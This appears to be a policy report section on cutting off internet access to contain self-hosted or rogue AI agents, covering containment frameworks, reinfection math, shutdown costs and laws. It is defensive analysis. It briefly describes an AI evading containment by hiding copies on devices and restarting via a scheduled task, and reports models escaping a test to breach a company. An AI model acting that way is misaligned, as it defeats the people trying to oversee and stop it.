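Segments are rarely completely separate, because departments share files and administrators manage computers everywhere. Guan and colleagues therefore also recommend zero-trust systems, which check every access request, even from inside the company. Horwitz lists weak segmentation among the problems that security staff already know about, so many networks presumably resemble the worst case more than they should.

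An internet provider can't do any of this for a customer, because it controls the line into the building but not the switches and Wi-Fi inside, which the owner controls. Many home routers offer a guest network that keeps visitors' devices away from the household's own, but a family whose laptops share one ordinary Wi-Fi network has no such barrier. In case B, the agent could still move to other computers in the same homes and offices after an order to cut several thousand lines.

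Defenders may also react too late. Guan and colleagues think a worm this slow gives companies more time to respond. But Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days before a company detects an intrusion, and by the seventh day the worm was on most of the experimental network. A company with good monitoring might do much better, especially because Guan and colleagues made no effort to hide the worm.

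### Containment before eradication

A disconnected agent can keep running, so somebody still has to remove it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates containment from "threat neutralization", which removes the danger and in most cases means eradication.

He designed the framework for catastrophes in which an AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control would take enormous resources. An agent that sends fraudulent invoices from a home computer is far less serious, but his three classes of response still help classify the different kinds of network cutoff.

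| Class | Containment measures | Comparable step against a self-hosted agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, or isolating systems within at most one facility | Disconnecting one household or office |
| 1 | Restricting or shutting down networks, data centres or robots | Disconnecting a region or country |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Switching off the electricity in homes |

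Network shutdown is in the middle class because it would do serious harm but less than a long power cut. Under Gruetzemacher's rule, no one should use a measure unless the damage from the incident roughly matches the damage the measure would do. He also needs a class above network shutdown because a local model can keep computing without the internet until its electricity is cut. He considers a complete global shutdown particularly difficult, a view also found in the RAND study.

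He also distinguishes adversarial incidents, in which an AI resists control, from accidental ones. In an accidental incident, many harmless agents might react to each other so quickly that people lose control. Disconnecting the agents could end the incident, and the authorities could reconnect them fairly soon. Against an adversarial AI, each restriction has to stay in place until somebody verifies that the threat is gone.

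Gruetzemacher warns that lifting the restrictions too early "resets the clock" to the situation before containment. The remaining copies regain everything the cutoff took from them, including their targets and their contact with each other. He imagines an AI that hides pieces of itself on people's devices and leaves behind a small program that follows the news and restarts the AI when the restrictions end. That would take considerable planning and hacking skill, but a simple agent could achieve much the same with a scheduled task that checks the connection every hour.

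He says that leaving the network off indefinitely, even after the power returns, would almost certainly keep the threat contained. If the authorities had cut only the power, they could disable the network before turning the power back on. He doubts that anyone would accept a permanent loss of the network unless the alternative were close to human extinction.

The framework's Class 1 measures work only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities control, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a system on consumer devices may not depend on it. He also leaves out how to detect an incident and verify that it is over. The decision to reconnect depends on that verification, because a government that has cleaned most of the machines may not know whether any are still infected.

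### Fifty machines after reconnection

Suppose an agent is running on 1,000 machines when the government disconnects the country, and it can't spread during the cutoff. Clean-up removes it from 95% of them, leaving 50 infected. The government then restores the internet, and the number of infected machines doubles every two days.

| Days after reconnection | Machines with the agent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
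| 2 | 100 |
| 4 | 200 |
| 6 | 400 |
| 8 | 800 |
| 8.6 | 1,000 |

To return to 1,000, the number has to grow twentyfold, which takes log₂(20), or about 4.3, doublings. At two days per doubling, recovery takes about 8.6 days. If the cutoff lasted two weeks, the country would have been offline longer than the agent needed to recover.

Each tenfold reduction in the number of machines still infected after clean-up delays the agent's recovery by only another 6.6 days, because the remaining infections still multiply at the same speed. If clean-up removes 99% of the infections, ten machines remain and the agent needs 13.3 days to recover. If it removes 99.9%, one machine remains and the agent needs 19.9 days.

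Patching slows the agent's spread. Cleaning a machine removes the agent but may leave the security flaw that let it in, so the machine can be reinfected. If each copy tries computers at random and succeeds only on unpatched ones, patching half of the vulnerable computers would halve the number each copy infects per day and raise the doubling time from two days to four.

| Vulnerable computers with the patch | Doubling time | Time from 50 back to 1,000 |
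|---|---|---|
| None | 2 days | 8.6 days |
| 50% | 4 days | 17 days |
| 75% | 8 days | 35 days |
| 90% | 20 days | 86 days |

With 90% patched, the defenders have almost three months to find the last 50 machines. If they keep cleaning machines after reconnection, they may not need to patch that many. Suppose a machine now stays infected for ten days on average. In a simple epidemic model, the original two-day doubling then means that each infected machine infects about 4.5 others before somebody cleans it. Once more than about 78% of the vulnerable computers have the patch, that average falls below one and the agent gradually dies out.

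Matsuoka makes a similar calculation for a made-up population with two types of agent. Neither type could keep spreading alone, but they also infect each other, so across both types every 100 infections cause about 109 new ones. Isolating the agents and removing their stored instructions lowers this to about 38. At that rate, 50 infected machines would cause 19 new infections, then 7, then 3, then 1. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why defenders can stop the spread without blocking every route.

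These calculations assume that cleaning a machine removes the infection completely. Matsuoka warns that replacing the model isn't enough if a harmful instruction remains in the agent's saved memory or in an add-on. Restoring a backup made after the infection could also bring the agent back. The last 50 machines may be harder to clean than the other 950, because some will belong to people who are away, ignore warnings or want to keep the agent.

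Patching works only against an agent that spreads through a fixable flaw. If people got the agent from a popular download, someone would have to remove the download instead. Patches would also have to reach machines during the cutoff, either over connections left open for updates or on disks.

Reconnecting in stages would reduce the risk further. If the government first reconnected a tenth of the country, that area would contain about five of the 50 infected machines. After eight days at the original rate of spread, it would have 80, compared with 800 nationwide if the whole country had been reconnected at once. The 45 infected machines elsewhere would still be offline, and the government could disconnect the first area again if somebody had noticed the spread.

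## What damage would a cutoff do?

While people clean the infected machines, everyone else in the disconnected area goes without internet too. Economists have tried to estimate the cost, but different methods can give figures that differ by a factor of several hundred, and some of the worst harm can't be measured in money.

### Four ways to estimate the cost

The simplest method comes from *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year* (West, 2016), a study for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. West multiplies a country's yearly output, or GDP, by the fraction of the year the shutdown lasts and by the share of the economy that comes from the internet. For a regional shutdown, he also multiplies by the share of the population affected. He then adds $1.54 for every dollar of direct loss, a figure taken from research on how many other jobs each internet job supports.

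West estimates that a week without the internet in the United States would cost at least $54.1 billion, about 15% of a normal week's output. The internet sector produced 6% of the country's $18.4 trillion annual output. The estimate assumes that the whole sector stops, that it never makes up the lost sales, and that the rest of the economy loses more than the internet sector. West calls his estimates conservative because they leave out lost taxes, lower productivity and damage to confidence. Lost taxes are already part of lost output, though, so adding them would count the same money twice.

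Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), which Facebook commissioned, takes earlier estimates of how much economic growth changes with internet use and applies them in reverse to estimate the loss when use falls to zero. For a highly connected country, it puts the average loss at $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people, compared with $0.6 million for a poorly connected one. Deloitte warns that these figures may be too high for very short shutdowns, because the earlier estimates describe changes over years. It expects long or repeated shutdowns to cost much more, because companies invest less and switch to more expensive suppliers.

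The third method is a free online calculator, NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool* (COST). It builds on West's formula and a separate model for sub-Saharan Africa that, according to the Internet Society, includes indirect effects and informal businesses. NetBlocks calls the results "rough estimates". The tool also has a political purpose, since NetBlocks' founder, Alp Toker, told Trudeau of Index on Censorship that "financial figures make authorities listen". This is a reason to check the assumptions, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

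Governments often order shutdowns during unrest, and the unrest would hurt the economy even without a shutdown. Only the fourth method tries to account for this. In *Net Loss*, Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem (2024) criticize earlier work for lacking rigorous economic analysis and neglecting jobs and investment. Their model, which the Internet Society (2025) uses in its NetLoss calculator, first uses conflicts, elections and earlier shutdowns to predict how long shutdowns last. It then estimates how the predicted length relates to output, unemployment and foreign investment.

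This works only if elections and earlier shutdowns don't affect the economy in any other way, which is doubtful. An election can worry investors by itself, and Deloitte expects repeated shutdowns to do lasting damage. The calculator also multiplies the loss by the share of that year's shutdowns that were the same type. In the Internet Society's example for India, this cuts the estimated cost of a ten-day total shutdown by 65%, to $83 million, simply because most of the country's other shutdowns blocked particular services.

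To compare the methods, suppose a country produces $500 billion a year, or about $1.37 billion a day, and loses the internet for one day.

| Method | Share of the day's output lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| West, with his average internet share for developing countries | 12.4% | $170 million |
| Deloitte, example with high connectivity | 1.9% | $26 million |
| Deloitte, example with low connectivity | 0.4% | $5.5 million |
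| Internet Society, example for India | 0.03% | $0.4 million |

The highest estimate is more than 400 times the lowest. The examples assume different kinds of countries, but even for a well-connected country, West's method gives a figure several times Deloitte's. The lowest estimate is hard to believe for a total shutdown because it implies that the economy would barely be affected.

*Free Discontinuity Regression* (Gunsilius and Van Dijcke, 2023) examines a one-day internet shutdown in Rajasthan, India, which the authorities ordered in 2021 to prevent cheating in an exam. The study used anonymous phone activity around places of economic interest, including locations that apps had stored. Its statistical method searches the map for sudden jumps in activity, which allowed it to locate the edge of the shutdown and compare the two sides. Economic activity was 25 to 35% lower on the disconnected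 side.

This is much more than any method in the table would suggest, but phone activity isn't the same as output. Some people near the edge may have crossed to the connected side to shop, which would exaggerate the difference. Gaps in the stored locations could also look like lost activity. And customers who stayed home that day may have bought the same things the next day.

### Egypt, India, Iran and the world

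The best-known estimate of the cost of Egypt's 2011 internet and phone shutdown is $90 million. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, multiplied $18 million a day in lost telephone and internet revenue by five days. It called this a minimum because it left out e-commerce, tourism and call centres, according to a statement reproduced in *The economic impact of shutting down Internet and mobile phone services* (Werthein, 2011). Egypt's outsourcing companies alone earned about $3 million per working day from foreign customers. According to AP's *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011), the OECD also feared that Egypt would find it harder to attract foreign companies, though that effect would be hard to separate from the revolution's.

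*The Anatomy of an Internet Blackout* (Kathuria, 2018) estimated that India lost $3.04 billion from 16,315 hours of shutdowns between 2012 and 2017. Its method is closer to Deloitte's than to West's, since it estimated elasticities from Indian data and applied them to each shutdown. The Quint reports the main elasticity as a 1.6% rise in output per person for every 10% rise in mobile traffic. The estimated loss averages about $186,000 an hour, compared with about $572,000 an hour from West's figures for India, which put the loss at $968 million for about 70 days of disruption in 2015 and 2016. The two studies cover different periods, so the difference in method may not explain the whole gap.

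Estimates of what internet shutdowns cost Iran differ mainly in which losses they include. Fox News' *Iran bleeds $1.56M every hour from internet blackout restrictions amid economic crisis* (2026) cites an analyst who used COST to estimate that the January 2026 shutdown cost $37.4 million a day. Iran's communications minister gave a similar figure of $34.5 million, according to BirGün's *İran'da internet kesintisinin bilançosu* (2026). Fox News also quotes the minister as saying that the wider economy was losing about ten times as much as the digital economy.

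During the next shutdown, an official of Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated direct losses at $30 to 40 million a day and indirect losses at another $70 to 80 million a day. The shutdown lasted 88 days, according to *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026). At the official's rates, direct losses would total $2.6 to 3.5 billion, and direct and indirect losses together would total $8.8 to 10.6 billion.

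*The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* gives the latest worldwide total, $19.7 billion for 2025. Its publisher, Top10VPN, is a commercial site that reviews VPNs and campaigns against shutdowns. It used COST to estimate the cost of 212 government disruptions in 28 countries. Social media blocks, which leave people online, account for 45% of the hours. Russia accounts for $11.9 billion of the total, including $3.73 billion for a measure that let through only about the first 16 kilobytes of data from many Western websites. Top10VPN describes the $3.73 billion figure as a high-level approximation. The worldwide total suggests that shutdowns are expensive, but it isn't a good guide to the cost of cutting off an agent.

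### Hospitals, exams and hidden abuses

None of these estimates includes deaths that occur because a hospital can't reach a doctor. The UN human rights office's *Internet shutdowns* (2022) describes hospitals that couldn't contact their doctors in emergencies, and delays to urgent care, medicine deliveries and the maintenance of medical equipment. In March 2015, Pakistan switched off mobile networks within five kilometres of a parade in Islamabad. West reports that the shutdown affected a major hospital and an airport.

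Emergency calls may still work if a government cuts only internet access. Some shutdowns have included the phone network, as in Kashmir in 2019. People then can't call an ambulance, and the authorities can't send them flood or attack warnings. A government that wanted to contain agents would have little reason to stop ordinary phone calls, but it would need to check in advance which emergency services depended on the internet.

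A cutoff can also interrupt payments. The UN human rights office lists disrupted financial transactions and money transfers from relatives abroad among the harms of internet shutdowns. In Myanmar, shutdowns reportedly kept local aid groups from seeking and receiving funds. Brink News' *The Costs of Rising Internet Shutdowns in India* reports that regional shutdowns hurt online freelancers and e-commerce businesses most. A freelancer who misses a deadline may lose pay as well as working time.

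The harm is probably greatest where the state has moved its services online. Internet Society's *The Human Cost of Internet Shutdowns in India* reports that India has delivered 9.2 billion documents digitally and that health care, banking, transport and education now rely on the internet. Human Rights Watch says Indian shutdowns can interfere with people's access to social security, work and food. A week's delay in a benefit payment can matter far more to someone who depends on it than the effect on GDP suggests.

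In Kashmir, long internet restrictions kept students from online classes and teaching materials. Elsewhere, students have missed entrance exams. Students can often catch up on missed lessons, but they may lose a year if they miss an annual exam.

Shutdowns can also hide violence. The UN human rights office reports that they held back information about serious abuses in Myanmar, Sudan and Iran, and suspects that some governments ordered them for that purpose. It also says that preventing people from documenting and reporting abuses seems to contribute to further violence. A government that cut the internet to stop an agent might not intend to hide abuses, but its police and soldiers would still be harder to monitor.

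The UN report draws on consultations and 80 submissions from governments, organisations and others. It is better evidence of which harms shutdowns cause than of how many people suffer each one.

### Cutting off the people who fix the machines

A cutoff also hinders the clean-up. Suppose a company has 2,000 computers in several cities and normally installs a security fix on all of them overnight. Without the internet, ten technicians who each visit 30 computers a day would need nearly a week.

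Security teams in different companies warn each other about new attacks, and the first team to understand an agent can save the others days of work. After a national cutoff, a team inside the country might not be able to receive warnings from abroad or send suspicious files to foreign laboratories. Home users would have trouble finding instructions for removing the agent.

A cutoff would also make infected machines harder to find. A sinkhole, the server that investigators put in place of a botnet's command server, can record only machines that contact it, and disconnected machines can't. If the agent's copies use a common server, investigators should therefore collect the copies' addresses before the cutoff. Victims would also stop complaining, which the authorities could mistake for a sign that the clean-up had succeeded.

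Internet-wide scans may remain misleading after a country reconnects. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that the number of Iranian machines visible to the scanning company Censys didn't go back to normal after either shutdown in 2026. It rose to about 3.6 times the earlier level and stayed high. In the second recovery, the scans showed machines returning gradually over three weeks, although the networks had begun to come back at almost the same time. Censys can also keep a machine in its records for up to 72 hours after it stops responding. Estimates of how many computers still need a fix could be badly wrong if they rely on these counts.

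Keeping connections open for update servers, security teams and hospitals would reduce these problems, provided that the agent couldn't use them too.

### When would a cutoff pay for itself?

Suppose again that a country produces $500 billion a year, and that a national cutoff stops 10% of each day's output. This assumption lies between West's estimate and Deloitte's. The cutoff then costs about $137 million a day. If it prevents 30% of the harm the agent would otherwise do, the break-even point is:

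harm per day = cost per day ÷ share of harm prevented = $137 million ÷ 0.3 ≈ $457 million

In money alone, the cutoff is therefore worth its cost only if the agent threatens to do more than $457 million of harm a day. If Deloitte's 1.9% is right, that threshold falls to about $87 million.

The harm from fraudulent invoices would rarely reach either level. If victims pay 1% of the 500,000 daily invoices assumed earlier for case B, at $2,000 each, they lose $10 million a day. Even a cutoff that stopped every invoice would cost almost 14 times as much as it saved.

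The result changes with the details of the cutoff.

| Cutoff | Cost per day | Harm prevented | Break-even harm per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| National, as above | $137 million | 30% | $457 million |
| National, with 40% of lost output made up later | $82 million | 30% | $274 million |
| National, with two thirds of the prevented harm happening after reconnection | $137 million | 10% | $1.37 billion |
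| Region with 5% of output and 5% of the machines | $6.8 million | 1.5% | $457 million |
| Region with 5% of output and 80% of the machines | $6.8 million | 24% | $29 million |
| Filtering at a tenth of the national cost | $13.7 million | 10% | $137 million |

After the cutoff, a factory can make up some of its lost output by working overtime, but a restaurant can't recover the lunch sales it missed. The agent may also catch up by sending the invoices it wrote offline. If it does, the break-even point in the table triples.

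A regional cutoff is a better trade-off than a national one only if the machines running the agents are concentrated in that region. Otherwise, limiting the cutoff to one region reduces the damage and the number of those machines disconnected by a similar proportion.

A national cutoff can pass the break-even test and still be a worse choice than filtering. If the agent does $500 million of harm a day, the national cutoff prevents $150 million of it and costs $137 million, a net gain of $13 million. Filtering prevents only $50 million but costs $13.7 million, a net gain of about $36 million. The national cutoff is the better choice only when the harm exceeds about $616 million a day.

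A longer cutoff has the same daily break-even point if the daily cost and the share of harm prevented stay constant, but they probably won't. Deloitte cites a model of American car-parts makers in which the losses from a ten-day outage are greatest towards the end. The cutoff may also stop preventing harm before it ends. Suppose a ten-day cutoff costs $1.37 billion, but defenders finish their work after four days and the last six prevent nothing. The whole cutoff would be justified only if the agent threatened about $1.14 billion of harm on each of the first four days.

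### Who is hurt by each kind of cutoff?

| Measure | Who is hurt | Effect on the clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting one customer | Everyone who shares the line | Small if clean-up sites stay available |
| Filtering | Users of the blocked services, and of unrelated sites at the same addresses | Small unless the filter blocks security tools |
| Regional cutoff | Everyone in the area, especially people who have only a phone | Outside teams can travel in with fixes |
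| National cutoff | The whole population, and customers and relatives abroad | Teams lose foreign help |
| Global cutoff | Everyone, including countries without the agent | Teams everywhere lose contact |

Disconnecting one customer is by far the least damaging measure, though someone in the household could still lose a day's work. It is also the easiest to reverse if the provider disconnects the wrong home.

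Even a regional measure can do fairly little damage if it is narrow enough. To prevent cheating in exams in 2025, Jordan blocked only messaging apps, for at most 90 minutes at a time, at a few phone masts near exam centres. Top10VPN considered the disruption too small to include in its total. But Jordan knew where and when the exams would take place, while a government looking for a hidden agent would usually know much less.

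Slowing the internet down also seems cheaper than switching it off. Deloitte estimates that halving its speed costs 0.15% of daily output, less than a tenth of what a full shutdown costs in its example of a highly connected country. But halving the speed would hardly hinder an agent, and slowing the connection enough to stop the agent from copying its model would also make many ordinary services unusable.

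No published method credibly estimates the economic cost of a global cutoff. In West's formula, the loss is proportional to the length of the shutdown and the size of the economy. That is questionable even for one country, which can still get supplies and repairs from countries that are online. If every country is offline, a delay in one can hold up factories and hospitals in another.

### If the threat is catastrophic

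The UN human rights office says blanket shutdowns "can never be justified". In a UN press release (2022), Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, said the harms "virtually always exceed any hoped for benefit". They were judging shutdowns that governments had ordered over protests, elections and exams. A shutdown to stop an agent that might kill large numbers of people would be a different case.

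Suppose a week-long national cutoff costs $959 million, and a catastrophe would destroy a full year's output, $500 billion. The cutoff would then pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.8%. Counting the lives at stake would strengthen the argument. This is a serious argument for accepting a cost that would be far too high if the aim were only to stop fraudulent invoices.

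However, it can justify almost any measure if nobody has to support the probabilities with evidence. Suppose a government acts on every warning of a catastrophic agent, and only one in 20 is real. It would impose 20 week-long cutoffs for each real threat, at a total cost of about $19 billion. To justify that cost, the cutoff during the real threat would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by almost 4 percentage points. Each false alarm would also cause some medical and social harm that the $19 billion doesn't include.

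The government would first need evidence that the agent exists and could do what officials fear. Investigators could take a copy from an infected machine and run it on an isolated network to measure how fast it spreads and see what it still does without the internet. If it can carry out its most dangerous actions offline, the case for a cutoff is much weaker.

*Lessons from Digital India for the Right to Internet Access* (2022) suggests that a temporary cutoff could be justified when data-stealing malware has infected the computers on a network. This is easiest to accept when only the infected network is cut off. To justify cutting off a whole country, the government would have to show that narrower measures, such as quarantine and filtering, were too slow, and that defenders could use the time offline to remove the agent or fix the flaw it exploits.

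A government may not have all this evidence in the first hours, and waiting could be fatal if the agent spreads quickly. But officials can claim an emergency that nobody outside the government can check. After hackers attacked the state-owned Bank Sepah in June 2025, Iran's government said it was restricting the internet to prevent further cyberattacks, according to TRT Global's *Iran alami pemadaman internet besar-besaran*. Independent experts could test a claim about an agent during the cutoff if the government gave them a copy of the agent.

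## Who could order a cutoff?

Even if a cutoff is justified, somebody needs the legal power to order it. Providers can disconnect individual customers on their own authority, and several governments have emergency powers over whole networks. Lawmakers designed most of those powers for wars, disasters and telephone networks. The shutdown bills introduced in the US Congress in 2026 do address AI, but they mostly target developers.

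### What providers can do without an order

Broadband contracts usually forbid customers from using the connection for fraud or attacks on other computers, and let the provider suspend service if they do. A provider that receives convincing complaints about an agent's fraudulent invoices can therefore cut off the customer without asking a court or a minister. The customer can complain or sue, but normally only after losing the connection.

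Filtering is more restricted, because many countries have net-neutrality rules, which require providers to treat all traffic alike. In the European Union, Article 3 of Regulation 2015/2120 forbids providers from blocking or slowing particular content, applications or services except to obey a law or an official order, to protect the security of the network and of customers' devices, or to deal with congestion. Even then, they may do so only as much and for as long as necessary, and national regulators monitor compliance.

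The security exception would probably cover blocking a server that spreads a harmful agent to other people's computers, since that is much like spreading malware. It fits fraudulent invoices less well, because they harm the people who pay them but don't damage the network or anyone's device. A provider would also struggle to justify blocking every site that offers models for download because a few customers might misuse them. It would want an official order for a block like that, and the first exception covers such orders.

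American providers have more freedom under federal law because an appeals court struck down the net-neutrality rules in January 2025, though some states have their own.

### Emergency powers over networks

| Power | Who decides | Ground | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Communications Act, section 706 (wires) | The President | War or a threat of war | No judge has to approve first |
| US Standard Operating Procedure 303 (mobile service) | State or federal homeland security officials | Mostly secret | A federal centre checks the request |
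| UK Communications Act 2003, section 132 | A minister, through the regulator Ofcom | Public safety, public health or national security | The provider can respond afterwards or go to court |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Part 2 | The monarch on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if time is short | A serious and urgent emergency | Both Houses of Parliament, and the courts |
| Constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Each government | Security, national law, public order or decency | National law; the ITU doesn't have to approve |

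Section 706 is the broadest American power and the most disputed. Once the President has proclaimed a state or threat of war, he can close any "facility or station for wire communication" or put it under a government department's control. The law doesn't mention the internet, because it dates from 1934 and Congress extended it to wires during the Second World War. Its definition of wire communication covers signals of all kinds sent by wire or cable, which seems to include broadband. The argument against that reading is that Congress was thinking of telephones and telegraphs, and never clearly chose to let one person shut down most of the country's commerce and speech. The courts don't appear to have settled the question.

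To shut down radio communications, the President needs only a national emergency or a public disaster. Phone masts and satellite links use radio, so he could arguably shut them down more easily than home broadband. A criminal's invoice agent would hardly count as a threat of war, but a foreign state's worm might.

Standard Operating Procedure 303 dates from 2006, when officials worried about bombs that terrorists could set off by phone. It covers shutting off mobile service in a single tunnel or a whole city, so it wouldn't affect an agent on a fixed line. The Department of Homeland Security has kept most of the text secret, and in 2015 an appeals court largely sided with it. Outsiders therefore can't tell what evidence officials need to order a shutdown.

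The two British laws differ mainly in scope. Section 132 applies to one provider at a time, and Ofcom can restrict a provider's service without suspending it. The Civil Contingencies Act allows almost any measure that is proportionate to the emergency. Emergency regulations lapse seven days after the government puts them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Even if approved, they lapse after 30 days, though the government can then make new ones. The Act lists disruption of a communication system among the harms that can make an event an emergency, so ministers who ordered a cutoff would be causing a listed harm to prevent a different one.

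Nearly every country belongs to the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Article 34 of its constitution preserves each member's right to cut off private communications that appear dangerous. Article 35 lets a member suspend international service altogether if it immediately notifies the others. Neither article lets a government disconnect another country's machines or requires it to disconnect machines that attack other countries.

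### The American shutdown bills

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) describes a power to slow or stop any AI system "that can cause catastrophic harm", but the text of the bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is narrower.

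The bill would bind only companies that run an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Anyone who runs or offers such a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

The exemption for non-commercial users makes little difference to self-hosted agents. A criminal who sends fraudulent invoices for profit isn't a non-commercial user, but he doesn't sell access to the model or earn $500 million from it, so the bill wouldn't bind him. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year and consider how developers release their models' parameters. It could therefore extend the bill to more developers of open-weight models, but it couldn't remove the exemption.

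Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down its system once a "covered incident" has occurred outside testing. Such incidents include a system resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring or pursuing a goal that nobody intended. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. In the earlier example for case B, victims lost $10 million a day to fraudulent invoices, so the damage would reach $100 million after ten days. Even then, it is unclear whether the fraud would count as unintended, since the criminal intended it but the developer didn't.

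A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. The order would stay in force while the Secretary reconsidered, and the bill sets no expiration date for the order. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

None of this gives the government power over internet providers. The government also could not carry out a cutoff itself, as the news agency Anadolu points out, because the companies would carry out the orders on their own servers.

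Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for organisations that want to secure AI agents, as Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) describes the aim as finding, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks. Such standards could help a company find a worm on its office network, but they would do little about an agent running in somebody's home.

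In August, Lieu urged Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the end of the year. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), Congress had not enacted any general law for stopping AI systems by 4 October. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* covers two more proposals from November, California's recommendation for an emergency shutdown power and an outline of a federal SAFE AI Act. Neither was law by 23 November.

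### Why an order to the developer misses a downloaded model

A shutdown order to a developer stops the agents that use its servers, but not those that run on a downloaded copy of the model. The developer has no connection to these copies and often doesn't know who has them.

A developer could release the model with a program that needs a server's approval each time it starts. But users can load the parameters into another program without this check. Anyone who removes the check can also share the unrestricted version.

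Marlin, a critic quoted in Computer Weekly, objects that criminals can use open or foreign copies that "no US order can reach". This is a good reason not to treat the bill as protection against self-hosted agents. It is a weaker objection to the bill itself, because the models behind the summer's break-ins were closed and their developers could switch them off. Lieu's argument for urgency in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) refers specifically to "advanced closed-weight models".

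Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, proposes a duty to maintain a way of stopping an agent at every site where that is possible. He also proposes emergency authority to order a stop "at the infrastructure layer", which could include internet providers as well as cloud companies. Existing law requires much less. In 40 AI laws and policy documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, Perez found only seven with binding requirements to stop a system, and none that fully covered when a stopped system could run again.

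### What officials did in RAND's exercises

Starting in spring 2025, the RAND Corporation ran four two-hour exercises to test how officials might respond to a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercises, in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. The scenario then moved forward a week, and participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

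The participants' choices depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before it spread further. They thought doing both would be very hard. Section 706 raises a similar difficulty. It lets the President close wire networks only during a war or a threat of one, and officials may not know for days whether they face either.

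Participants found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Isolating data centres would help against agents in the cloud, but wouldn't affect a model on a home computer.

They were much less confident about a wide shutdown. In all four exercises, participants doubted that the United States could shut down vulnerable vehicles, robots and control systems on a large scale. They wanted to know which systems were most at risk, how to unplug those first and how to coordinate with the companies that ran them. In one exercise, participants also worried that the AI might have compromised the communications they needed to organise a response. Many concluded that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to such a widespread AI, and that the country needed a detailed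 plan before a crisis.

The exercises are better evidence of which questions officials would ask than of what they would do. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The participants also had only two hours, faced a fictional threat and did not have to answer to voters.

### Should governments prepare the power in advance?

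A government without a suitable legal power to order a cutoff may use a poorly suited one. On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez reports that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding, and that Anthropic didn't restore Fable 5 worldwide until 1 July. A hurried order to internet providers could be similarly overbroad and affect far more people.

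A law written in advance could be much narrower. It might let officials order providers to disconnect only the lines and servers that investigators had linked to a particular agent, for at most 72 hours unless a judge extended the order. It could also require officials to publish each order and keep emergency services online. Providers could practise disconnecting and reconnecting.

The difficult part is deciding what should trigger a cutoff. The Bureau of AI criticizes both California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" for not defining the evidence required. A threshold of ten deaths or $100 million in damage is far easier to verify, but the government would have to wait for the harm to occur. If the number of copies doubled every day, it would grow about a thousandfold during a ten-day wait. A better trigger for a self-hosted agent might be a test on an isolated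 network showing that it can spread by itself, together with a minimum number of confirmed infections. Investigators could check both before the damage became severe.

Review by a judge also takes time. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes a bill that would give an outside evaluator up to 72 hours to report a risk of catastrophe. The Commerce Department would then have to convince a federal judge before it could stop a model's release. Three days are acceptable when the model is still on the developer's servers. But an agent that is already spreading could multiply eightfold in three days, so a judge would probably have to review a cutoff just after it began.

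Expiry dates only partly protect against abuse, because officials can keep issuing new orders, as the Indian state of Manipur did with 44 short ones. A government could also use a harmful agent as a pretext to silence a protest, and if the evidence were secret, nobody could contradict the claim. Marlin warns that criminals might steal a shutdown switch or fake an order. A power limited to disabling single lines would add little risk, because providers can already do that. A system that sent binding orders to every provider at once would be a much more attractive target.

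Officials might also use the power too late or not at all. Perez describes a man who fell on an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and later died. People passed him for more than 20 minutes, and nobody pressed the stop button, though anyone was allowed to. An official who could disconnect a country would have far stronger reasons to hesitate.

The main obstacle to a cutoff may be technical rather than legal. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI, and they found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. For agents, the main obstacle was usually a lack of technical means. The classification is only as reliable as the two models, but the result fits self-hosted agents well, since a court order doesn't help anyone find the machine an agent is running on.

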